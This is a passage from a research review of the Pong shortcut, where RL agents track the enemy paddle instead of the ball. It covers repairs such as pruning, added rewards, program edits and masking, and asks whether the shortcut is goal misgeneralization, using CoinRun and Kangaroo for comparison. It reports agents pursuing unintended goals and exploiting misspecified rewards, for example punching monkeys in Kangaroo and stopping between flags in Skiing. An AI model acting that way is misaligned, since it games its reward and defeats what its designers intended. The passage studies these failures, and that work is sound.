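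A fourth approach is to train agents against opponents that differ in how closely they follow the ball. If agents learn the shortcut because the enemy paddle is a reliable guide, they should rely on it less when the opponent follows the ball less closely. Neuwirth and Riley ran a similar experiment with two opponents in their own version of Pong, but those opponents also played differently, which changed the rallies. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the game unchanged and shifting the enemy paddle only in the images the agent receives, in a chosen share of training frames.

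## How was the shortcut removed, and at what cost?

Delfosse and colleagues removed the shortcut by deleting the enemy paddle from the SCoBot's list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent scored as well as the old one in ordinary Pong. They also tried giving the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle near the ball, and other researchers edited a readable program or masked parts of the picture. These repairs lowered scores only slightly, but most of them need both software that supplies the positions of named objects and a person who already knows what the agent should be watching.

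### Deleting the enemy from the list

*Pruning* means deleting something from an agent's inputs so that its policy cannot use it. In a SCoBot, an expert can delete an object, a property, a relational function, or the use of a function on one pair of objects. The expert can also delete redundant actions.

Delfosse and colleagues describe two ways to prune the enemy in Pong. One is to stop the software from computing the vertical distance between the two paddles. The other, which they used in the experiment, is to remove the enemy from the list of objects altogether. The second is safer, because the gap between the paddles is the sum of two other gaps:

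enemy − player = (enemy − ball) + (ball − player)

In the invented frame used earlier, the sum is (124 − 126) + (126 − 96) = 28. A network that still receives these two gaps can add them and keep using the shortcut. Removing the enemy from the list prevents this because no relation can then involve the enemy.

The retrained agent averaged 17.5, with a standard deviation of 1.8, while the unguided agent averaged 17.2. Training took 5 hours 42 minutes instead of 7 hours 41 minutes, probably because the software had fewer relations to compute. Two moving objects form only two ordered pairs, down from six.

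These figures do not isolate the effect of removing the enemy from the agent's concepts. According to the paper's list of pruned concepts, the guided Pong agent also lost colours, orientation, speed, the trajectory and centre functions, straight-line distance, and the two moves that combine a turn with the fire button. Some of these deletions may have made learning easier and hidden a small drop in performance caused by removing the enemy.

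The guided agent can also play NoEnemy, but this was certain in advance. The hidden paddle still returns shots, and the pruned agent never received its position, so for this agent NoEnemy is the same game as the original. LazyEnemy is a harder test of a pruned agent because a still opponent changes the rallies.

### Winning without seeing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues explain that the pruned agent wins with steep shots, which are hard for the enemy to catch. A steep ball changes height slightly faster than the enemy paddle can follow. To play a steep shot, the agent needs only the heights of the ball and its own paddle. If the ball is about to arrive at height 126, the agent centres its paddle 6 or 7 pixels above or below that height, so that the ball hits one of the three pixels at the paddle's end.

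A pruned agent no longer receives the enemy paddle's position, which it could have used to aim away from its opponent. In ordinary Pong this loss matters little, because the enemy paddle is nearly always close to the ball's height. The same correlation that made the shortcut possible lets the agent estimate the enemy's position from the ball's. If the ball's height is 126, the agent can infer that the enemy is near 126.

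A human opponent, or the one in LazyEnemy, may be far from the ball, and an agent that could see the opponent's paddle could aim for the gap. The pruned agent cannot do this, so its score in the ordinary game does not fully measure what it has lost.

### Rewarding the agent for staying near the ball

Delfosse and colleagues introduced their second repair to solve a different problem, which is that an untrained agent almost never wins a point. They estimate how rarely this happens as follows:

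1. The ball can arrive anywhere in a range of 156 pixels, and six pixels of the paddle produce a steep shot, so a badly placed paddle plays one with a probability of 6/156.
2. The enemy still catches about 22% of steep shots, so the chance of a winning shot is 6/156 × 0.78, or about 3%.
3. At 3% per attempt, the agent needs 1/0.03, or about 33, attempts on average.
4. An attempt takes about 60 steps from the serve to the reward.

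Multiplying the last two numbers gives 2,000 steps. Delfosse and colleagues write "~2200", which is closer to the 2,230 steps they measured.

To make useful feedback more frequent, the researchers added a reward at every step based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. With this reward, an agent at the start of training played a winning shot about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as without it.

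They describe the reward as larger when the distance is smaller, but the printed formula is just the distance:

R = D(player, ball).y

Taken literally, this rewards the agent for moving away from the ball. Their general formula for added rewards multiplies each concept by a coefficient, so a negative coefficient would fix the problem if the distance is always positive. If the distance is signed, as in the worked frame, a negative coefficient would still reward the agent for staying far above the ball. The reward they describe would have to be something like −|b − p|, where b and p are the heights of the ball and the paddle. In the worked frame this gives −30, and it rises to 0 when they are level. Their code presumably does something similar, since winning shots became more frequent.

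Delfosse and colleagues add that agents trained this way "do not rely on the enemy to master the game". They give no score, decision path or test in an altered game to support this, and the added reward may not guarantee it, because an agent that copies the enemy paddle also stays close to the ball. By the earlier rough estimate, such an agent's error has a standard deviation of about 4 pixels, so it misses the ball's position by about 3 pixels on average. A paddle placed at random would be about 52 pixels away on average. Copying the enemy therefore earns roughly 94% of the improvement over random placement that the added reward offers.

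The added reward gives training a much steadier signal in favour of following the ball instead of the enemy. In the original game, following the ball earns more reward only when the gap between the two decides a point. With the added reward, it earns slightly more at every step.

This signal discourages steep shots, because they require the paddle to be off-centre and the added reward is highest when the paddle is level with the ball. If the reward counts pixels at full weight, a 6-pixel offset for a single step reduces it by more than the 1 point that the shot can win. The coefficient therefore has to be small enough to keep steep shots worthwhile, but Delfosse and colleagues do not give its value.

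The researchers saw this kind of side effect in Skiing. They first rewarded the agent for being close to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

### Replacing one cue in a program

INTERPRETER, the method introduced in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turns a trained network into a short Python program that a person can edit. Like VIPER, it copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree. The main differences are that INTERPRETER limits the size of the tree and allows a test to compare the difference between any two quantities with a threshold. The tree can therefore use the gap between the ball and the paddle even if nobody has listed that gap as an input. By default, INTERPRETER fits ten trees, adding 10,000 game steps of data each time, which takes minutes on an ordinary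 processor.

The published Pong program scores 15.5 and has six conditional tests. Its coordinates are rescaled, so the thresholds are not in pixels. In words, it works like this:

| Is the ball far below the paddle? | Where is the ball? | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Far over on the enemy's side | Up |
| Yes | Anywhere else | Down if the ball is even further below, otherwise stay |
| No | Roughly the enemy's half | Down if the enemy paddle is above a set height, otherwise up |
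| No | Roughly the agent's half | Up or stay, depending on the ball's position |

The enemy's height, written Enemy.y in the code, appears in only one test. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues replaced it with Ball.y and ran the edited program without retraining. They report equivalent performance in the original game and no drop on LazyEnemy.

Unlike the shortcut described so far, which copies the enemy paddle, the program moves the agent's paddle down when the enemy paddle is high and up when it is low. It does this only while the ball is on the far side of the screen. When the ball is nearer the agent, the program bases its move on the ball. The paper's analysis ranks the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle as the most important quantity in its Pong program.

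LazyEnemy can still disrupt this program. The enemy paddle stands still while the ball crosses the enemy's half towards the agent, so the test keeps returning the same result and may send the agent's paddle a long way in one direction. With Ball.y in place of the enemy paddle's position, the result can change as the ball moves.

The edit therefore repaired a program that already relied mostly on the ball, which is an easier case than the unguided SCoBot. A SCoBot's tree can be edited in the same way. In the worked example, the test dist(enemy, player).y > 24 would become dist(ball, player).y > 24. The agent would still move down with the ball at 126, but no longer with the ball at 60. However, a tree with hundreds of nodes may use the enemy in many tests, including tests of its velocity or of the midpoint between it and the ball, and an editor would have to find a sensible replacement for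 each.

Swapping cues works well in Pong because the two heights are almost equal, so a threshold chosen for one also suits the other. If the misleading cue and the proper one were on different scales, the editor would need a new threshold. The edit also leaves the original network unchanged, so a new program extracted from that network may rely on the enemy paddle again.

### Masking the picture

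In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) present a repair that leaves the enemy paddle in view. They use software to find the objects in each frame and black out everything else before passing the picture to a convolutional network. Besides the object masks and binary masks described earlier, they tested class masks, which give each kind of object its own shade, and "planes", which put each kind in a separate picture.

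They trained PPO agents on the original game for 40 million frames, with three agents for each kind of input, and tested each agent over ten games. Another set of agents received a list of object properties instead of a picture. The table gives interquartile means, with intervals in brackets.

| Input | Original | LazyEnemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen images | 21.00 | -4.38 [-11, 0] | Not reported |
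| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 [20, 20] | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 [-2, 20] | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 [3, 14] | 21.00 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 [-1, 20] | 21.00 |
| List of object properties | 21.00 | -21.00 [-21, -21] | -20.88 [-21, -21] |

Object masks almost removed the drop on LazyEnemy. The other masks reduced it, but their agents' scores still fell by about 9 to 13 points, and the intervals for binary masks and planes are wide enough that some of those agents may have kept the shortcut. The benefit of object masks also varies between studies. In the comparison of six deep agents described earlier, the agent with object masks scored 12 on LazyEnemy.

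The perfect scores in the original game are partly due to an easy test. The agents trained with sticky actions but played the test games without them. The 30 test games may therefore be very similar to one another and provide less independent evidence than the narrow intervals suggest.

In the hidden-enemy tests, the paddle probably disappeared from the masks as well as from the screen, because the performance of agents that received the list of properties collapsed, and that list came from the same software as the masks. If so, all four kinds of masked agent could win without seeing the enemy.

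Yet three of the four did clearly worse when the enemy paddle was visible and standing still. This matches the earlier example of a policy that mixes the two cues, which still follows the ball when the enemy disappears but misplaces its own paddle when the enemy's is at the wrong height. The changed rallies in LazyEnemy could also explain part of the drop in performance.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks help because a convolutional network is biased towards relations between things close together on the screen. The ball touches the agent's paddle when it matters most, while the enemy paddle is always on the far side. A list of numbers has no such layout, so the enemy's height is as easy to use as the ball's. This explanation fits the collapse of the agents given the list, but the agents given ordinary images had the same kind of network and still lost 25 points. Masking itself must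 therefore help, although it is still unclear how.

They also say their result contradicts a claim by Delfosse and colleagues that solving the Pong problem requires extracting symbols, meaning named objects and properties. The result does show that a network can largely avoid the shortcut without a list of named quantities. But the SCoBots paper argues mainly that such a list helps people discover the problem, and masks do not help with that.

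Masking does more harm in games where the background matters. In Riverraid, a game about flying along a river, masks remove the riverbanks. Agents with masks still learned the usual course and scored around 8,000, about the same as agents with full images. When Blüml and colleagues changed the course of the river, agents with full images still scored 6,689, while those with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932.

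### Programs written by a language model

*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network that plays an Atari game with a Python program. A language model revises the program using records of play and the rewards. In Pong, the program receives the positions of the player, the ball and the enemy from OCAtari.

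One experiment compared revising the program after every step with revising it after a longer stretch of play. Over five trials, the longer records worked better in Pong. This fits the estimate of how rare rewards are, because a record of one step almost never includes a point.

Optimizing for score doesn't favor tracking the ball any more with the language model than with PPO. But the model's training text may include descriptions of how people play Pong, and the starting program may already steer by the ball. Both would make the shortcut less likely, though neither rules it out. As with INTERPRETER, a reviewer can search the finished program for any use of the enemy's position and test the program on LazyEnemy.

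### What a person has to know first

Each repair relies on different knowledge, and only some suit an agent that reads pixels. The last row refers to the agents described earlier that trained on LazyEnemy from the start.

| Repair | Retraining? | What a person must know | Possible for a pixel-based agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Yes | The agent can manage without the enemy | Only by covering the enemy in the picture |
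| Added reward | Yes | The paddle should stay near the ball | Yes |
| Editing a program | No | Which test is wrong and what should replace it | No |
| Masks | Yes | Which things count as objects | Yes, with an object finder |
| Training on LazyEnemy | Yes | The enemy's movement is misleading | Yes |

Training on LazyEnemy and editing both require someone to have identified the misleading cue. In practice, pruning does too. An expert unaware of the shortcut would have good reason to keep the enemy on the list, since human players watch the opponent to aim.

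Designing the added reward requires knowing which cue the policy should use, rather than which one it should ignore. This is easy in Pong, where the paddle obviously has to meet the ball, but harder in tasks where experts disagree about what a good policy should attend to.

Masks come closest to a fix that works without anyone first identifying the shortcut, because they were not designed around the enemy paddle and leave it visible. But all the agents scored 21 in the original game, so Blüml and colleagues could tell which masks worked only because earlier work had identified the shortcut and produced LazyEnemy.

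A readable program makes the shortcut easier to diagnose, but there is little evidence of how much easier. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy from 0 to 10, and INTERPRETER's program scored highest for explainability, interpretability, trust and ease of correction. However, the practitioners were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and the questionnaire did not test whether they could spot the line that used the enemy's height.

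For a pixel-based agent, the added reward is probably the easiest repair to try. The training software can read the ball's position from the game's memory to calculate the reward, while the network still receives only the picture, so the finished agent needs no object finder. A rough equivalent of pruning is to cover the left edge of every frame with a fixed strip. This would hide the enemy paddle, which moves only up and down, but it would also hide the ball whenever it passes behind the strip. The agent would have to train with the strip in place, since an agent that has learned to use the enemy paddle fails when that paddle disappears.

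## Is the Pong shortcut a misaligned goal or a brittle skill?

The published scores are consistent with either a misaligned goal or a brittle skill. An agent that loses on LazyEnemy may be skilfully following the enemy paddle, which under most definitions counts as pursuing the wrong goal. But it may also be trying to hit the ball and misjudging where it is, which is a failure of skill. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look at where the agent puts its paddle while it loses.

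### What the terms require

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong problem *goal misalignment*, meaning that the agent's side-goal agrees with the target goal only in training. The target goal in Pong is to catch the ball and return it past the enemy, and the side-goal would be to stay level with the enemy paddle. The definition includes no requirement for how well the agent must still play once the two goals no longer agree. In the HackAtari paper, they use *goal misgeneralization* for shortcut learning in reinforcement learning generally.

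Langosco, Koch and colleagues had earlier defined goal misgeneralization more narrowly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Under their definition, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. If the agent no longer does anything sensible, they call it a capability failure.

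Their formal test compares two explanations of an agent's recorded path τ. Either something pursuing a goal produced the path, averaged over possible goals, or a fixed rule (a "device") produced it, averaged over possible rules. The agent counts as goal-directed if, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a policy that got stuck.

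Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set out these conditions:

- The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting.
- It keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires. A model is capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a model from scratch.
- Its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal, meaning that there is a non-trivial task at which it does nearly as well as possible.

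The model does not need to represent the goal internally or want anything.

More recent work still requires competence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes acting capably in new situations from using that capability for the designer's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes robust capability in the new setting in its formal definition. It uses a separate term, *goal-environment ambiguity*, for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Pong comes very close to this ambiguity, because the enemy paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. It is much less clear whether the agents stay competent when the two goals call for different behaviour.

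### CoinRun, the standard case

CoinRun is a platform game with many software-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, because only the coin earned it, but in training, running to the end had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

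Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin both visible and invisible. An agent trained with the coin at the end scored almost the same either way, so it probably collected coins by accident. An equivalent test in Pong would hide the ball and leave the enemy paddle visible. An agent that relied only on that paddle should keep winning, unless the unfamiliar image disrupted its play.

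Even in CoinRun, moving the coin did not show whether the agent's side-goal was to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different side-goal from the part that chooses actions.

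In slides about the paper, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

### The case for a misaligned goal

NoEnemy cannot provide the evidence, because the agent has no enemy paddle to follow. Agents play it about as well as a random player would, and Shah and colleagues explicitly exclude models that break down or act randomly. The result is closer to the changed contrast than to the moved coin. LazyEnemy is more useful because the enemy paddle stays visible but is in the wrong place, like the end of the level in CoinRun after the coin has been moved.

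The closest published parallel is another example from Shah and colleagues, in which an agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. A partner bot often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while it collected penalties. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected the mistake. If a Pong agent follows a motionless enemy paddle in the same way, it has the same problem, but it is far less able to detect it because its policy is fixed and its input is only a few frames.

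In that experiment, the score helped distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from a breakdown in skill. Acting randomly usually earned 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert earned a large negative total. Pong scores can't show this difference, because random play already averages -20.7 and the worst possible return is -21. An agent that skillfully follows the enemy paddle should even beat random play on LazyEnemy by returning flat shots. The PPO agents did beat random play, but an agent that follows the ball badly might do so too.

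### The case for a brittle skill

Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. Knowing where the ball is would therefore be a capability. Blüml and colleagues say that the agent uses the enemy paddle to estimate the ball's height. On that description, the agent still pursues the intended goal but has a poor way of telling where the ball is.

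This distinction affects which repairs should work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is wrong, it could also make the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently. In Pong, a better estimate of the ball's position should help an agent whose goal is to hit the ball, but it would be of no use to an agent whose goal is to stay level with the enemy paddle.

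An agent with a brittle skill can behave identically to one with a misaligned goal. The first might move towards its estimate of the ball's height but always use the enemy's height as that estimate, while the second moves towards the enemy's height directly. They choose the same action in every state, so we can't tell them apart from recordings of their play. Shah and colleagues' definition depends only on behaviour, so both would count as following the enemy, whatever their reasons.

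That definition can also be very broad. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues apply it to image classifiers, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They say one can interpret its goal as detecting rulers. On that reading, the Pong shortcut could easily count as a misgeneralized goal, but so could most shortcuts, so the label would add little.

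Their capability condition is harder to meet. The short Pong program from INTERPRETER probably meets it, since the single edit described earlier let it play LazyEnemy without a drop in performance. Shah and colleagues count this kind of direct edit as tuning in a toy example about booking flights, where the system has three meaningful numbers to adjust. But even before the edit, the program did not copy the enemy paddle's position, so its goal was not obviously to follow the enemy.

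For a deep agent, the equivalent test is to continue training it on LazyEnemy and see how quickly it recovers. The HackAtari paper already provides a baseline, the learning curves of agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start. If a previously trained agent reached the same score much faster, it would have kept most of its skill.

Ordinary Pong may also be too uniform to teach a robust skill. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce such a skill, because agents otherwise tend to memorise sequences of moves that work only in training. CoinRun has many generated levels, while Pong has one court and one opponent. The agent described earlier, which won nearly every point with the same shot, seems more likely to have memorised a sequence of moves than to have learned to play in general.

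### What to look for on LazyEnemy

Although a pure copier's reasons leave no trace in its actions, real agents also play steep shots, and that gives researchers more to look at. In the invented frame used earlier, the ball is at height 126 and the motionless enemy paddle is at 44. These are the main possibilities:

| What the agent's paddle does | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Goes to height 44 and stays level with the enemy as the ball arrives | A side-goal of following the enemy |
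| Goes to about 44, then shifts 6 or 7 pixels just before the ball arrives | Playing a steep shot at a ball it has misplaced |
| Starts towards 44, then turns towards 126 when the ball is close | Playing for the ball, with a late correction |
| Sticks at an edge or moves without regard to either object | A broken skill, with no goal to attribute |

The timing in the second row is informative because an agent whose only goal is to stay level with the enemy has no reason to shift when the ball arrives. After the return, when the enemy moves again, an agent with the side-goal should follow the enemy closely all the way, while an agent playing for the ball has less reason to.

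*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often trained agents choose each object in environments that contain two. A similar count on LazyEnemy would be simpler than the formula for paddle heights suggested earlier. A researcher could count how often the agent's paddle ends up nearer the ball's height and how often it ends up nearer the enemy's. A paddle at 50 would count for the enemy and one at 120 for the ball. A paddle that is usually far from both would suggest a breakdown.

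The Darmstadt papers mainly report scores for LazyEnemy. Delfosse and colleagues write in the HackAtari paper that agents learn to follow the enemy instead of the ball, but the scores are only indirect evidence of this.

Until someone publishes such recordings, "shortcut" is the safer name for the Pong problem. The problem fits Delfosse and colleagues' looser definition of goal misalignment if staying level with the enemy paddle counts as a goal. It does not yet meet the stricter definitions, because we can only guess that the agent pursues that goal competently.

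### Kangaroo, where the reward is wrong

The SCoBots paper also describes agents that misbehave for a different reason in Kangaroo, where the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb from the bottom floor to her captive joey at the top. Delfosse and colleagues explain that punching monkeys earns more in total than reaching the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. They call this an ill-defined reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term *goal misspecification* for training objectives that fail to capture what people want.

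In Pong, the agent is rewarded for winning points, which is what the designers want it to do. But it relies on the wrong cue, the enemy paddle.

The two problems therefore needed different repairs. In Pong, removing the enemy from the list of objects was enough, without changing the game's reward. In Kangaroo, the researchers added a reward for climbing and for moving along each floor toward the joey, and the guided SCoBots then completed the level.

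| | CoinRun | Kangaroo | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reward match the intention? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What goes wrong? | Agent runs past the coin | Agent punches monkeys instead of climbing | Agent relies on the enemy paddle |
| When does it show? | When the coin moves | In the original game | When the enemy stops following the ball |
| Return at that point | Low | Can be high | Low |
| Does the agent keep its skill? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

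Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing something unwanted, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it trained with.

The Kangaroo scores only partly support the explanation. The guided SCoBot, which climbed, averaged 4,050, while the unguided one, which stayed below, averaged 2,777. If both figures are the game's own score, the unguided agent may not have discovered how many points it could get by climbing. The PPO agents that scored 0 after training without monkeys or coconuts also suggest this. However, the deep agent on the older v4 environment scored 13,297, so punching may well bring a better player more points than climbing, though Delfosse and colleagues do not say whether that agent completed any levels.

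The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes. An agent could learn from a bad reward and then generalize badly.

### What a high return certifies

A return shows only how well an agent plays against one opponent in one version of the game. Within those limits, it can be strong evidence. The PPO agents averaged 20.9 on v4, which means they lost about one point every ten games.

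That average doesn't show which objects the agent uses or what it would do if the ball and the enemy paddle were far apart, because the test games contain few such positions. Running 6,000 games instead of 60 would make the average more precise but wouldn't fix this. Testing whether an agent follows the ball or the enemy paddle requires games in which the two rules lead to different results. IMPALA's score of 6 on LazyEnemy is therefore better evidence that an agent follows the ball than DQN's higher score of 19 in the original game.

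The problem may barely affect the average return even if training includes some of those games. On LazyEnemy, PPO agents trained on the original game scored about 31 points less than those trained on LazyEnemy itself. If one game in a hundred were LazyEnemy, relying on the enemy would lower the average return by only about 0.3 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines training that instead minimises the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The whole 31 points would count towards that regret. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average return but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the policy the theory describes.

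A small share of varied games may still be enough in practice. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. Neither approach would help an agent that trains only on ordinary Pong, where the enemy always follows the ball.

### Why the choice of game matters

Pong strengthens the warning about returns because the game leaves so little to misunderstand. It has three moving objects and a reward that matches the aim, and researchers had used it for more than a decade. Nobody designed it to mislead agents. By contrast, Shah and colleagues concede that they built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so those examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

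The same simplicity limits how far the result extends. Few tasks offer a cue as convenient as an opponent programmed to stay beside the ball. More varied training might also break such a link, but only if the variation affects the misleading cue. CoinRun's levels differed in many ways, yet the coin was always at the end.

Long use is also weaker evidence of scrutiny than it seems, since most researchers were comparing scores. Pong is a poor place to observe the more worrying kind of failure because it demands so little skill and a failing agent just loses points. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only causes accidents.

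Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how common goal misgeneralization is by varying the features that stay fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them lead to it. Blüml and colleagues' comparison with human players can't provide that estimate. They chose the 15 games and variants partly because most agents did worse on them, so the high failure rate partly reflects that choice.
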